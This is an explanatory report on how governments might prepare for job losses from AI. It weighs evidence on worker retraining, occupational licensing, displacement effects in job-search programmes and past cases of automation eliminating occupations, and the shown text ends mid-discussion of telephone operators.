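# Public preparation for AI-driven job loss: the debate over retraining, licensed occupations, bureaucracy and accreditation

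## Job loss, retraining and licences: the terms of the debate

Artificial intelligence can now do a good part of many office workers' jobs, and governments face growing pressure to prepare for the job losses this may cause. About three-quarters of American adults fear job losses from AI, according to an average of several polls in *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Brookings. The usual proposal is a retraining programme, meaning publicly funded teaching that moves displaced workers into different jobs. Here, a displaced worker is someone who has lost a job, through no fault of their own, because the employer no longer wants them to do that work.

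There are two opposing arguments against relying on retraining. Some people think licences, regulation and civil service rules will keep people in many jobs regardless of what AI can do, which would leave less job loss to prepare for. Others expect AI to shrink many occupations at once, leaving retrained workers few jobs to move into. Most of the research on either argument comes from the United States, where the states, not the federal government, write most licensing law.

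### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is one piece of work, such as preparing a tax return. A job is one person's bundle of tasks, such as the post a particular accountant holds at a particular firm. An occupation, such as accountancy, is all the jobs with a similar bundle of tasks. AI takes over tasks, which may or may not lead to people losing their jobs.

In The Guardian's *Want job security in the age of AI?* (2025), Gene Marks, who holds an accountant's licence in Pennsylvania, expects that within a few years software will competently do research, prepare tax returns, analyse financial statements and make financial planning recommendations. Marks expects human accountants to keep advising and consoling clients, evaluating and communicating.

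Suppose Marks is right and software takes over tasks that fill 60% of an accountant's hours (the number is invented). A firm with 100 accountants and the same amount of business then needs only 40. But accounting is now cheaper to supply, so clients may want more of it. If they want two and a half times as much, the firm needs all 100 again, working full time on what used to be 40% of the job. Economists call this possibility the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist who noticed that coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the same effect in May 2026, saying that if 90% of a job is automated, the remaining 10% "expands to be 100% of what people do". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, sets that remark beside several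 much gloomier ones that Amodei made before and after it.

An occupation's AI exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. It does not measure how many jobs will be lost. People often take exposure to mean danger, but *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explicitly warns that high exposure need not mean lower demand for a job. The paper also compares seven sets of exposure predictions, one of them built from usage data from Anthropic and OpenAI, and finds that they differ markedly because the researchers made different assumptions. Still, models published since 2020 repeatedly find that better-paid and more complex occupations tend to be more exposed, unlike in earlier waves of automation.

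### Licences, certifications and accreditation

Three kinds of official or semi-official approval come up constantly in this debate, and everyday speech mixes them up.

A licence is government permission to do certain work for pay, and doing that work without one is illegal. A certification shows competence but does not stop anyone else from doing the work. In *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics says that government agencies issue licences and non-governmental bodies issue certifications. Cosmetologists and schoolteachers hold licences. Project managers and computer technicians often hold certifications, which an employer may require even though the law does not.

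Accreditation is official approval of a school or course, not of a worker. Students often need their school or course to be accredited before they can get public aid or sit a licensing exam. An American medical school, for example, needs accreditation before its students can take the national exam that leads to a physician's licence.

A certified public accountant, or CPA, holds a licence, despite the word "certified". To get one in Pennsylvania, Marks needed a college degree and two years of work in public accounting, and had to pass an exam. In most American states anyone may prepare a tax return for pay, but only a CPA may give a formal opinion on a company's audited accounts. That opinion is a reserved act, a task that the law lets only licence holders perform, and an unlicensed person who offers one commits unauthorised practice. This restriction resembles a sign-off rule, which requires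 a named human to approve a result no matter who or what produced it. An accounting firm can have software do much of the checking and still need a CPA to sign the opinion.

Occupational licensing was rare in the United States in 1950 but now covers between a fifth and a quarter of workers, which is about as precise as the evidence allows. In *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) use a database of state and federal laws on more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. They estimate that the share of the workforce in occupations with a licensing requirement rose from about 5% in 1950 to over 20% today. Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, estimate a rise from the same 5% to roughly 25% by the early 2000s. In the government's household survey for 2025, 21.6% of employed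 Americans reported holding a licence. These figures are not quite comparable, because Carollo and colleagues count workers whose occupation has a licensing law in their state, and they caution that this is not a count of people with licences. On any of these measures, the share is at least twice that of union members, who make up about 10% of American workers according to the economics blog Conversable Economist.

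Most of the growth in licensing came from new laws, though in recent decades the shift of employment towards services has mattered more. States sometimes begin with a milder rule, such as requiring practitioners to register without proving any skill. Carollo and colleagues found that more than half of these milder rules eventually gave way to full licensing, and that states seldom repealed licensing requirements. Their data support both of the usual explanations for licensing. States licensed earlier and more widely where a mistake could seriously harm the customer, and they were quicker to license where immigration had brought more competition for people already in the jobs.

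The United States is not unusual in the share of workers it licenses. Hartley and Kleiner studied 44 countries and found that the typical country licenses about 25% of its workers, with Denmark at 14% and India at 42.5%. The American rate is higher than those of Sweden, France, Italy and the United Kingdom and lower than those of Germany and Japan.

Licences are spread unevenly across occupations, which the national average does not show. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*.

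| Occupational group | People employed | Share holding a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 10.4 million | 71.3% |
| Legal | 1.9 million | 59.8% |
| Education, training and library | 9.5 million | 48.3% |
| Business and financial operations | 10.2 million | 17.3% |
| Sales | 14.2 million | 14.7% |
| Office and administrative support | 16.4 million | 8.9% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.7 million | 6.4% |
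| All occupations | 163.5 million | 21.6% |

Even these shares are a rough guide to how many workers licensing protects. The survey asks people whether they hold a licence, and some hold one they don't use. The Bureau gives the example of a computer technician who also has a real estate licence.

### What public preparation usually means

Public preparation for job loss mostly takes four forms, all of which already exist to some degree in the United States. Training grants pay for courses, and their main federal source is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* draws on records of more than 1.6 million spells of training in WIOA programmes between 2012 and 2023. Just under half of trainees sit in a classroom, according to Brookings, and those who train for a particular occupation go most often into health care and transportation. Job-search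 help is the cheaper service under the same Act, and many people receive only that. Income support, chiefly unemployment insurance, keeps a household going while someone looks for work or studies. Advance planning means finding out early where jobs will be lost, and the Upjohn Institute's *Preparing workers for AI* argues for better federal statistics, real-time data and forecasting to do this. Planning is probably the least developed of the four. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) argues that most workforce programmes are designed to react to layoffs, and that help works better when it arrives before an employer files its legal notice of a mass layoff. New proposals tend to expand existing programmes. For example, the bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in autumn 2026 would expand unemployment benefits, workforce programmes and retraining.

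### The two arguments

The protection argument runs as follows.

1. The law reserves much work for humans.
2. The law will stay as it is.
3. So job loss from AI will be limited, and governments have less to prepare for.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, writing as pmarca in March 2023, made the boldest version of the argument that regulation will limit AI-driven job loss. In *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, Andreessen claimed that "AI is already illegal for most of the economy" and soon will be for nearly all of it. Technology has pushed prices down for years in lightly regulated sectors, such as televisions, while prices have climbed in education, health care and housing. Andreessen blames those increases on barriers including occupational licensing, monopoly, price fixing and regulators captured by the industries they oversee. As the price gap widens, the regulated sectors take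 up more of the economy. Andreessen concludes that AI can't raise overall unemployment because technology can't get into those sectors. Someone could reject the claim about licences and keep the rest of the argument, or the other way round.

Marks turns the same idea into career advice, telling people to get almost any state licence. *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Job Loss During Recessions?* explains the legal mechanism in terms of substitution, since an employer may give an unlicensed worker's tasks to a licensed one but may not legally do the reverse. The argument that licences protect workers from AI extends this restriction from unlicensed people to machines.

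The whole-occupation argument has a different shape.

1. AI will shrink many occupations at once.
2. Retraining works by moving people into occupations that are not shrinking.
3. So retraining will reach few of the people who lose their jobs.

Amodei has done more than most to spread the debate's first premise, that AI will cause widespread job loss. In a January 2026 essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he expected AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. At Davos the same month, the Miami Herald reported, he said this might differ from the decline of a single industry because AI's "cognitive breadth" means it could hit finance, consulting, law and technology together, leaving workers with fewer fields to switch to. He calls such a technology a "general labor substitute for humans". *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* projects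 that by 2027 between 78% and 92% of administrative and financial occupations in a first tier of metropolitan areas will cross its threshold for moderate risk, while none will in a second tier. These are all forecasts. As of July 2026, Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's company, Anthropic, had found no material rise in American unemployment from AI.

The second premise comes closer to describing how retraining is meant to work. A bookkeeper whose employer has closed trains as a medical technician, which helps because hospitals are hiring. If many displaced workers seek the same openings, each one's chances fall. This effect, called crowding, gets worse as more occupations shrink at the same time.

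Andreessen's and Amodei's arguments both end in doubt about retraining, but they are incompatible in their strongest forms, because Andreessen predicts limited job loss and Amodei predicts that many occupations will shrink at once. Andreessen's forecast is about law and politics and doesn't depend on AI being weak; he grants, for the sake of argument, that the old fears about machines might be right this time. Amodei's is mainly about technology and how fast firms adopt it. The Carnegie Endowment notes that predictions diverge sharply because they depend on factors such as the speed of AI progress, how fast AI spreads, its price and how well it can replace human labour.

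Each view could still be right about some workers. Seven in ten healthcare practitioners hold a licence, compared with fewer than one in ten office and administrative workers, who are the larger group. A single accounting firm can employ both a licensed partner who signs audits and an unlicensed assistant who prepares tax returns. In the same column, Marks promises licensed professionals the best job security ever but pities the customer service agents, software developers, and marketing and accounting staff without a licence, and expects AI to replace many of them within a few years.

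## What retraining has done for workers who lost their jobs

Many of the people Marks expects AI to replace already go to American job centres. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) reports that customer service representative was the most common previous occupation among people who took WIOA training, followed by cashier and freight labourer. After training, 16.1% drove heavy trucks, by far the largest group. Another 10% worked as registered or practical nurses and 3.1% as medical assistants, while 3.2% worked in customer service, down from 4.2%. Truck drivers and nurses need a licence, so for many trainees the course is partly a way to qualify for one.

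Evaluations of retraining programmes have produced mixed results, partly because they use different comparison groups. The programmes' reputation is worse than those results suggest. Molly Kinder, a senior fellow at Brookings, calls retraining "one of the worst-performing categories of labor market intervention" in a Miami Herald column.

### Why before-and-after figures mislead

In 2023, 70% of people in WIOA's core programmes had jobs in the second and fourth quarters after leaving. Jacobs (2025) points out in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* that they weren't compared with a control group. Some participants would have found work anyway, and the figure can't show how many.

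People tend to sign up for training when their earnings are unusually low. In an invented example, a worker normally earns $10,000 a quarter, loses the job, earns $6,000 in the quarter before training and is back up to $9,000 a year later. Comparing earnings before and after training would put the course's effect at $3,000 a quarter, even though the worker still earns $1,000 less than normal and a former colleague who never trained might be earning $9,000 too. Economists call the fall in earnings before training the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who wrote about it in 1978.

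The other difficulty is that people who train differ from people who don't. In Jacobs and Canedy's records, the median trainee was 30 and the median non-trainee 39. About 62% of trainees had low incomes, against 20% of non-trainees, and trainees had earned roughly half as much before the programme. More than three-quarters of trainees earned more afterwards, but almost any steady job would raise the earnings of someone who had earned so little. When Jacobs and Canedy compared trainees only with similar people who had not trained, the trainees' advantage disappeared.

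Matching of this kind works only as well as the records describe people. The records include age, schooling and last job, but not how much someone wants a new career.

### The randomised trial

A lottery deals with both problems, since chance alone decides who can have the training. In 2008 the US Department of Labor launched one to test the programmes under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), the law that WIOA replaced. The research firm Mathematica reports the results in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*. It chose local areas at random, 28 of which took part. It enrolled more than 35,000 job seekers there, most of them in 2012, and randomly assigned nearly all of them to three groups. The first group could use every service, including WIA-funded training. The second could get one-on-one help from staff but no WIA-funded training for 15 months. The third could use only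 the basic services open to any job centre visitor, such as a resource room for job hunting.

Access to Workforce Investment Act training did not raise earnings over the next 30 months. People with access to training at first earned slightly less than those who could get only staff help, probably because more of them were in class, but they later caught up. Only 41% of those who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it. About one in five people who enrolled left a course before finishing.

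Staff help did much better. People who could get it earned about $7,100 more over 30 months than people with only basic services, according to Mathematica's surveys, or $3,300 more over three years, according to a government database of earnings. The lower figure is probably more reliable because it doesn't depend on people's memories, though the database misses self-employment. Either gain is surprising because people in the staff-help group received, on average, only 27 more minutes of one-on-one help. Mathematica suggests that counsellors may have influenced which courses people chose, or supported them while they studied, even when other sources paid for the training. If so, some of the gain from staff help came from better-chosen training.

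The trial is weaker evidence against training than it looks. Only half of the people offered every service enrolled in any training, while 41% of those offered only staff help found a course anyway, using other grants or their own money. If training raised earnings by $1,470 a quarter, as a later study estimated for people from AI-exposed jobs, this gap of nine percentage points would make the two groups' average earnings differ by only about $130 a quarter, which ordinary variation in pay could easily hide.

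In their Mathematica report, Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) call the evidence on training inconclusive. They accept that the findings might have differed in a stronger economy or with more money. Unemployment averaged about 8% in 2012, and funding for the programmes was at its lowest in more than a decade.

### The evidence that training raises pay

The $1,470 comes from *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in August 2025. Training was not randomly assigned, so Benjamin Hyman and three other economists paired 108,215 spells of training with people who had received only job-search help. Both members of a pair left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of occupations ranked by AI exposure. Within those groups, the economists looked for the closest match on age, sex, race,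 education, location and receipt of benefits. They did not match on previous earnings, but compared them as a check and found that trainees and their partners had earned nearly the same in the three quarters before the programme.

In the three quarters after it, trainees from the more AI-exposed half of occupations earned $1,466 a quarter more than their partners, a gain of about 14%. Trainees from the less exposed half gained $1,945. (All of these figures are in 2010 dollars.)

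The occupation people trained for mattered more than the one they had left. Trainees who aimed at a more AI-exposed occupation gained $1,039 a quarter, 54% less than the $2,272 gained by those who aimed at a less exposed one. The economists report a 29% penalty for aiming at AI-intensive work because they compare the $1,039 with the $1,466 average for all trainees who came from exposed jobs. Some of the gap between the two groups may come from who chose which target, since the people aiming at exposed work already earned more before training and may have had less room to gain.

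The finding that 25% to 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable" is also weaker than it sounds. An occupation gets that label if people who trained after leaving it moved, on average, to work at least as AI-exposed and at least as well paid as that of the workers they were matched with. The label doesn't require that any of them learned to use AI. Among occupations that were already highly exposed, the share is only 21% to 23%.

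The economists also rank occupational groups by how well their workers retrain for AI-intensive work. Legal work ranks first, mostly because of paralegals, but they moved into jobs such as insurance claims clerk, which the economists think machines could presumably do. Office and administrative work ranks second from bottom because customer service staff tended to become truck drivers and movers, though truck driving may be the better choice for someone worried about AI.

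There are reasons for caution about the pay gains themselves. The economists kept only people with earnings in all six quarters, so the main result leaves out anyone who trained and then found nothing. The gains barely changed when they put people with zero earnings back in. Missing occupation codes are harder to fix. Local boards decide whether to report the codes, and only 22% of training spells had them. Trainees with and without codes looked similar in most respects, but they may differ in ways the records don't show.

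The pairs also differed in employment. Among people from exposed occupations, 30% of trainees still had a job when they entered the programme, against 20% of the people they were paired with. This could matter because people with a job usually find the next one more easily. The economists argue that selection is partly random because caseworkers decide who gets training. But caseworkers presumably favour applicants who seem likely to succeed, in which case part of the measured gain comes from the applicants and not from the course.

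The biggest worry for anyone planning for AI-driven job loss is that retraining may help least after a wave of layoffs, when the most people are competing for jobs. The gains came mostly from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by New York Fed economists, suggests that firms then consider applicants they would otherwise pass over, and a training certificate helps someone stand out. The question isn't settled, because a 2018 international review of more than 200 evaluations, by David Card and colleagues, suggests that programmes work better in weak labour markets.

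Most of these workers did not lose their jobs to AI. The data end in 2023, and Karen Ni, one of the study's four economists, told the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* that people in the sample could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as a regional office closing. They earned about $40,000 a year on average. Ni warned against concluding that everyone should join a training programme.

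### The evidence that it rarely changes the work

Jacobs, who works at the AI company Google DeepMind, and Canedy asked instead whether WIOA had moved people into work that machines are less likely to take over. They gathered about 23 million records of people who had completed a WIOA programme between 2017 and 2023, and scored people from −1 to 1, where 0 means no change. Half of the score is the change in wages. The other half is the change in how routine the person's tasks are, since the tasks that computers and industrial machines have replaced are mostly routine.

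The median score was 0.01, or practically zero. About 27% of people returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Actual outcomes are probably worse, because Jacobs and Canedy could only score people who had earnings afterwards.

People in the WIOA stream for dislocated workers, which mainly serves those laid off from stable jobs, did worse than people in the stream for low-income adults: 49% had a positive score, compared with 66%. The share was 65% among people in their early twenties and 47% among those in their early sixties. It also varied by state, from 67% in Alabama to 46% in New York.

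Jacobs and Canedy think much of this reflects what people earned before. Someone on near-poverty wages gains from almost any regular job, while someone who has lost a good salary struggles just to match it. Better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed to AI, so AI layoffs would probably send more people who had good salaries into retraining. On these numbers, WIOA has helped those people least.

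The New York Fed study and Jacobs and Canedy's study are mostly compatible, though they appear to conflict. Only 4.5% of Jacobs and Canedy's records involve any formal training. The rest are mostly people who had job-search help, and the New York Fed study used such people as its comparison group. So the finding that WIOA rarely moves people into different work is largely about people it never trained. About 39% of those who did train moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks, compared with roughly 22% of the untrained.

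The studies also measure success differently. Jacobs and Canedy judged jobs by how routine their tasks were, because computerisation was the automation that workers faced in those years. They accept that someone could score well by moving into less routine work that is more exposed to AI. The same worker might therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in the other.

Jacobs and Canedy matched 64,527 trainees with similar people who hadn't trained and found that training had almost no effect on the score (−0.009), whereas the New York Fed's trainees earned 14% more than the people they were matched with. The score mixes pay with routineness, so a rise in pay could disappear from it if trainees moved into slightly more routine jobs. Jacobs and Canedy also matched people on previous wages, which the New York Fed economists did not. But they had so few suitable comparison people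 that they used many of them more than once, and only 1.2% of their records had occupation codes for both before and after the programme. Neither estimate is strong enough to override the other. Training may well have raised pay for low earners when employers were hiring, but there is much less sign that it moved people into jobs less exposed to automation.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Both of those studies follow people for a year at most after the programme, which may be too short. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) can be studied over a longer period. Congress created it in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports, and it combined free training with extra months of income support. By 2009 people in training could draw that support for up to two and a half years (Leibenluft, 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*). A typical WIA trainee,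 by comparison, finished in about five months.

Government investigators decided which cases qualified for help, and some approved more than others. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) uses this variation. Cases went to investigators almost at random, so workers who got a lenient investigator should resemble those who got a strict one in everything except their chance of receiving help. Any later difference in earnings should therefore come from the help.

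The Census Bureau version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* covers 300,000 workers. Over ten years, approved workers earned a total of $50,000 more, partly because their pay was higher and partly because more of them stayed in the labour force. The yearly gain shrank over time and had disappeared by the end of the decade. In the most disrupted regions, approved workers were more likely to change industry and to move somewhere with better prospects. Hyman attributes the more lasting gains to the training rather than the income support.

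A 2012 evaluation found worse results. According to Jacobs's *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, people in TAA had lower employment than similar workers outside the programme for two years after their layoff, and still earned slightly less after four. Early losses are expected because people in class are not looking for work, but the losses at four years are harder to reconcile with Hyman's result. Hyman's design is probably stronger, because the 2012 evaluators had to match people who had chosen to take part with similar workers who were not in the programme. But Hyman's result applies mainly to borderline cases, where a lenient and a strict investigator would disagree.

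The larger failing of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was that it reached so few people. Leibenluft reports that officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in more than six years after 1962. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and the government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the following two years, under President Reagan. The programme certified about 280,000 workers in 2010, the most in any year since 1980, and Congress let it lapse in 2022. For most of TAA's history, workers had to show that trade had cost them their jobs, and it would probably be no easier to show that AI had.

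### Training tied to an employer

Results look best where an employer takes part from the start, as in an apprenticeship, where the worker learns in a paid job. The table gives the share of people in Jacobs and Canedy's records with a positive score, by type of training. Jacobs and Canedy calculated the scores in two ways. One uses people's occupations, which is more precise but covers very few records, and the other uses only their industries, which covers about half of the records.

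| Type of training | Records | Positive score, by occupation | Positive score, by industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 million | 58% | 48% |
| Occupational skills courses | 609,007 | 59% | 57% |
| On-the-job training | 100,196 | 61% | 53% |
| Customised training | 24,710 | 71% | 67% |
| Registered apprenticeship | 12,893 | 71% | 69% |

Apprenticeships and customised training, which Jacobs and Canedy also class as linked to an employer, have better results on both measures. Workers who take ordinary occupational courses, by far the most common type, do better than workers with no training by one point on the first measure and nine on the second.

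Some of the apprentices' lead must come from who they are. They were 28 on average, against 37 for other participants, and more of them already had a job. An employer had also picked them, which is a good sign. Jacobs and Canedy matched 1,483 apprentices with similar people and still found a gain of 0.038 on their scale, which is modest but clearly better than the result for training in general. They call the finding suggestive because the matched groups still differed in schooling and employment.

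Sector programmes have firmer evidence because researchers have tested several in randomised trials. These programmes train people for a group of related jobs in one industry, with local employers helping to shape the course. The economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed the trials and found substantial gains in earnings. They attributed the gains mainly to trainees moving into better-paid industries and occupations, and less to higher employment rates. The programmes usually screen applicants first, so the results may not hold for everyone who has lost a job.

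Mathematica also describes sector training as more promising than the courses in its own trial. Jacobs calls the evidence on it "overwhelmingly positive" but doubts that the gains would carry over to a much larger programme. He worries that sector training may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them. That objection matters more if AI shrinks many occupations at once. The trials can't test it because each one trained too few people to affect a whole labour market.

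Few Americans have had this help. According to Jacobs, WIOA's two main adult streams serve about 500,000 people a year, and about 200,000 of them get training vouchers. The vouchers cost roughly $500 million in total, or about $2,500 per recipient. By comparison, the federal government spends some $25 billion a year on Pell Grants for undergraduates. About 40% of WIOA trainees prepare for low-wage support jobs such as nursing assistant, which pays less than $25,000 a year.

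Part of retraining's poor record may be specific to the United States. Jacobs and Canedy cite research suggesting that the country does worse at retraining than other rich countries, and say their findings describe WIOA as it now runs, not retraining in general. In 2023–24, less than 10% of WIOA training was paid on-the-job training, and 2% was apprenticeships.

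## Why retraining may do little when a whole occupation shrinks

The evaluations of American retraining measured outcomes for trainees who made up a small share of job seekers. A programme for workers displaced by AI might have to train a large share of the job seekers in a city, who would all apply for the same jobs. Because of that competition, a programme that does well in a trial could achieve very little at that scale.

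### How crowding works

Suppose 100,000 people lose their jobs and employers elsewhere have 40,000 openings (these numbers are invented). If nobody trains, each person has a 40% chance of a job. If a programme trains 10,000 of them and employers hire 80% of those, or 8,000, then 32,000 openings remain for the other 90,000 people. Their chance falls to about 36%.

Employers still hired only 40,000 people, so the 4,000 extra jobs that trainees got because of the programme would otherwise have gone to other people. A researcher who compared the two groups would still find a gap of 44 percentage points and conclude that the programme was a great success.

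| People trained | Trainees who find a job | Others who find a job | Gap a researcher would measure | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40% | – | 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 36% | 44 points | 40,000 |
| 25,000 | 80% | 27% | 53 points | 40,000 |
| 50,000 | 80% | 0% | 80 points | 40,000 |
| 100,000 | 40% | – | – | 40,000 |

Suppose 100,000 displaced workers compete for 40,000 openings and employers hire trainees first. As the retraining programme expands, the measured gap in employment between trainees and other workers grows until trainees fill every opening, so the programme looks more and more effective even though it hasn't created any jobs. Beyond that point, trainees compete with each other for the same openings. Once all 100,000 have trained, everyone is back to a 40% chance of a job and has spent months in a classroom.

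Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the people who lose the lottery look for work in the same place as the winners. This probably mattered little in Mathematica's trial, because the trainees were few compared with everyone looking for work nearby. For the same reason, the trial can't show what would happen if most job seekers trained.

The example assumes that training doesn't change how many openings are filled, which is often wrong. Suppose there is a shortage of nurses, so that 10,000 of the 40,000 openings are for nurses and none of the displaced workers is one. Without training, employers fill only 30,000 openings, and each displaced worker has a 30% chance of getting a job. If 10,000 of them train as nurses and take those posts, total hiring rises to 40,000. The chance for the 90,000 who didn't train also rises, to 33%, because fewer people are competing for the other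 30,000 jobs.

Employers may also create more jobs when good applicants are easier to find. In the standard economic models of job search, they create enough jobs for everyone who searches harder, so nobody loses out. A French experiment was designed to test whether this happens in practice.

### The French experiment

In 2007 the French labour ministry began paying private agencies to help young graduates who had been out of stable work for at least six months. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues tested the scheme with two lotteries in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012). The first lottery set the share of eligible job seekers in each of 235 local areas who would be offered help (none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all), and the second picked the individuals. Nearly 30,000 people took part, according to J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*.

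The experiment is useful because it included areas where nobody was offered help. In the other areas, people who weren't offered help may have lost jobs to those who got it. Comparing them with people in the areas without offers shows how much they lost.

The help was mostly frequent meetings with a dedicated caseworker. Agencies got the full fee, between €1,600 and €2,100, only if the client found a job with a contract of at least six months and was still employed six months later.

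Among people who had no work at the start, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job after eight months than those in the same areas who got no offer. An ordinary trial would have made only this comparison. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than similar people in areas where nobody was offered help, so most of the apparent gain reflected a loss to people who got no offer. After a year, the apparent gain had disappeared.

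Crépon and colleagues also estimated the effect on the 35% of people who accepted the offer. For every 1,000 participants, 36 found a long-term job because of the programme, while 48 of the 2,300 people around them who got no help missed out on one. They warn against taking the net loss of 12 jobs literally, since the true figure could easily be zero. Had they ignored the effect on people who got no help, they would have estimated a gain of 57 jobs.

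Crowding was worst where jobs were scarce. In high-unemployment regions, among people who became eligible as the 2008 recession arrived, those left out of job-search help were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find a long-term job. There was no clear sign of crowding elsewhere. This makes sense if a slump limits the number of jobs, because job-search help then mostly changes who gets them.

Displacement may also help to explain the finding by Card and colleagues that programmes seem to work better in weak labour markets. Participants in the French scheme gained most in the weakest markets, but the people left out also lost most there. An evaluation that compared the two groups within a depressed town would count those losses as part of the programme's success.

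The experiment has weaknesses. If crowding works as in the example, people left out should do worse as the share offered help rises from 25% to 75%, but Crépon and colleagues couldn't detect this. They were unlikely to, because eligible graduates were only about a fifth of young job seekers and most of those offered help turned it down. The evidence of crowding is also clear only for men, and the researchers have no solid explanation for the difference between men and women.

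More importantly, the programme taught no new occupation. Job-search help can move one jobseeker ahead of others, while a nursing course can qualify someone for a post that would have stayed empty. Training should therefore displace fewer other jobseekers, though it probably displaces some. Crépon and colleagues cite a study by Ferracci, Jolivet and van den Berg of a French training programme for young unemployed people, which found that the programme's benefit shrank as the share of people trained in an area rose. They also cite a British study of job-search help that found no significant harm to people outside the programme, and a Danish one that found hints of substantial harm.

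### Shrinking destinations and falling pay

Even someone who gets a job after training needs to keep it long enough to recover the cost. Suppose a five-month course costs a worker $10,000 in lost wages (an invented figure) and then raises pay by $1,470 a quarter, the New York Fed economists' estimate for people from AI-exposed jobs. The worker needs nearly seven quarters to break even. If AI takes over much of the new occupation within a year and a half, the worker will have lost money on the course. Longer courses, which lead to the better-paid licensed jobs, take longer to pay off and so carry more of this risk.

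Retraining people for occupations that AI won't reach is difficult because experts have a poor record of identifying them. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, working with machine-learning researchers, judged that the technology of the day could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants, bank loan officers and messengers. Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) noted that none of the 37 had been completely automated. Steering trainees away from accountancy in 2013 would have been a mistake. Today's rankings may not be much better. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that several clerical occupations rank low on how much workers use AI now but high on how much it could do, and that even sound findings could quickly become obsolete as AI improves. The most common occupation for WIOA trainees to enter is heavy truck driving, which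 several companies are trying to automate.

Retraining can also lower pay. The number of openings isn't really fixed, partly because employers can usually absorb more workers if wages fall. Suppose a 1% fall in pay leads hospitals to hire 0.5% more nursing assistants (again an invented figure). Pay then has to fall by about 20% for hospitals to take in 10% more of them. The newcomers find work, but everyone already in the job earns less. Many WIOA trainees prepare for low-wage support jobs like this one, where pay has little room to fall.

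Evaluations that compare trainees with non-trainees miss this loss because existing nursing assistants are in neither group. The size of the loss would depend on how many people enter the occupation and whether demand for the work is growing anyway. The best evidence on this comes from an occupation that machines nearly eliminated a century ago.

### Whether whole occupations disappear

The argument against retraining depends on AI shrinking whole occupations, and there are few historical examples of automation eliminating one. Bessen, an economist at Boston University's law school, traced what happened to the 271 occupations in the 1950 census. Many were gone by 2010, but mostly for reasons other than automation. Boarding-house keepers disappeared for lack of demand, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete. Elevator operators were the only case Bessen could attribute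 largely to automation.

Automation usually takes over only part of an occupation, and the Jevons paradox can then save the jobs. In the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that the number of weavers grew. Cash machines took over much of the work of bank tellers and made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for years. (It has since fallen, as customers moved to banking online.)

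In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen used two centuries of American data on textiles, steel and cars to show that automation at first created jobs in each industry, because people bought much more of the product as it got cheaper. Once people had about as much as they wanted, further automation cut jobs. Bessen concludes that automation may not cause mass unemployment but may force workers to make difficult moves into new industries.

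Bessen's count is weaker evidence against the whole-occupation argument than it looks. It measures only whether occupations disappeared, but the problem for retraining arises even when an occupation loses half its jobs. It also leaves out telegraph operators, who lost their work to a new technology even if no machine did the same tasks. And it counts typesetting as a surviving occupation, although desktop publishing moved much of the work to graphic designers. Work often moves like this to occupations that need different skills. Bessen found that occupations that used computers more grew faster, but partly at the expense of others in the same industry, with low-paid occupations losing jobs and well-paid ones gaining them. Many people can therefore need a new occupation even when total employment holds up.

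Telephone operators would also pass Bessen's test, since the occupation still existed in 1950 and long afterwards. In 1920 it was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Over the next two decades, AT&T replaced most local operators in over half of its network with mechanical switches that let customers dial their own calls.

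AT&T usually switched a smaller city to dial telephone service all at once, but it switched similar cities years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to compare more than 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. After the switch, the number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80%.

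To find out what happened to the women who already had these jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next. Most women changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to link their records. They then compared operators in converted cities with operators elsewhere, and with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

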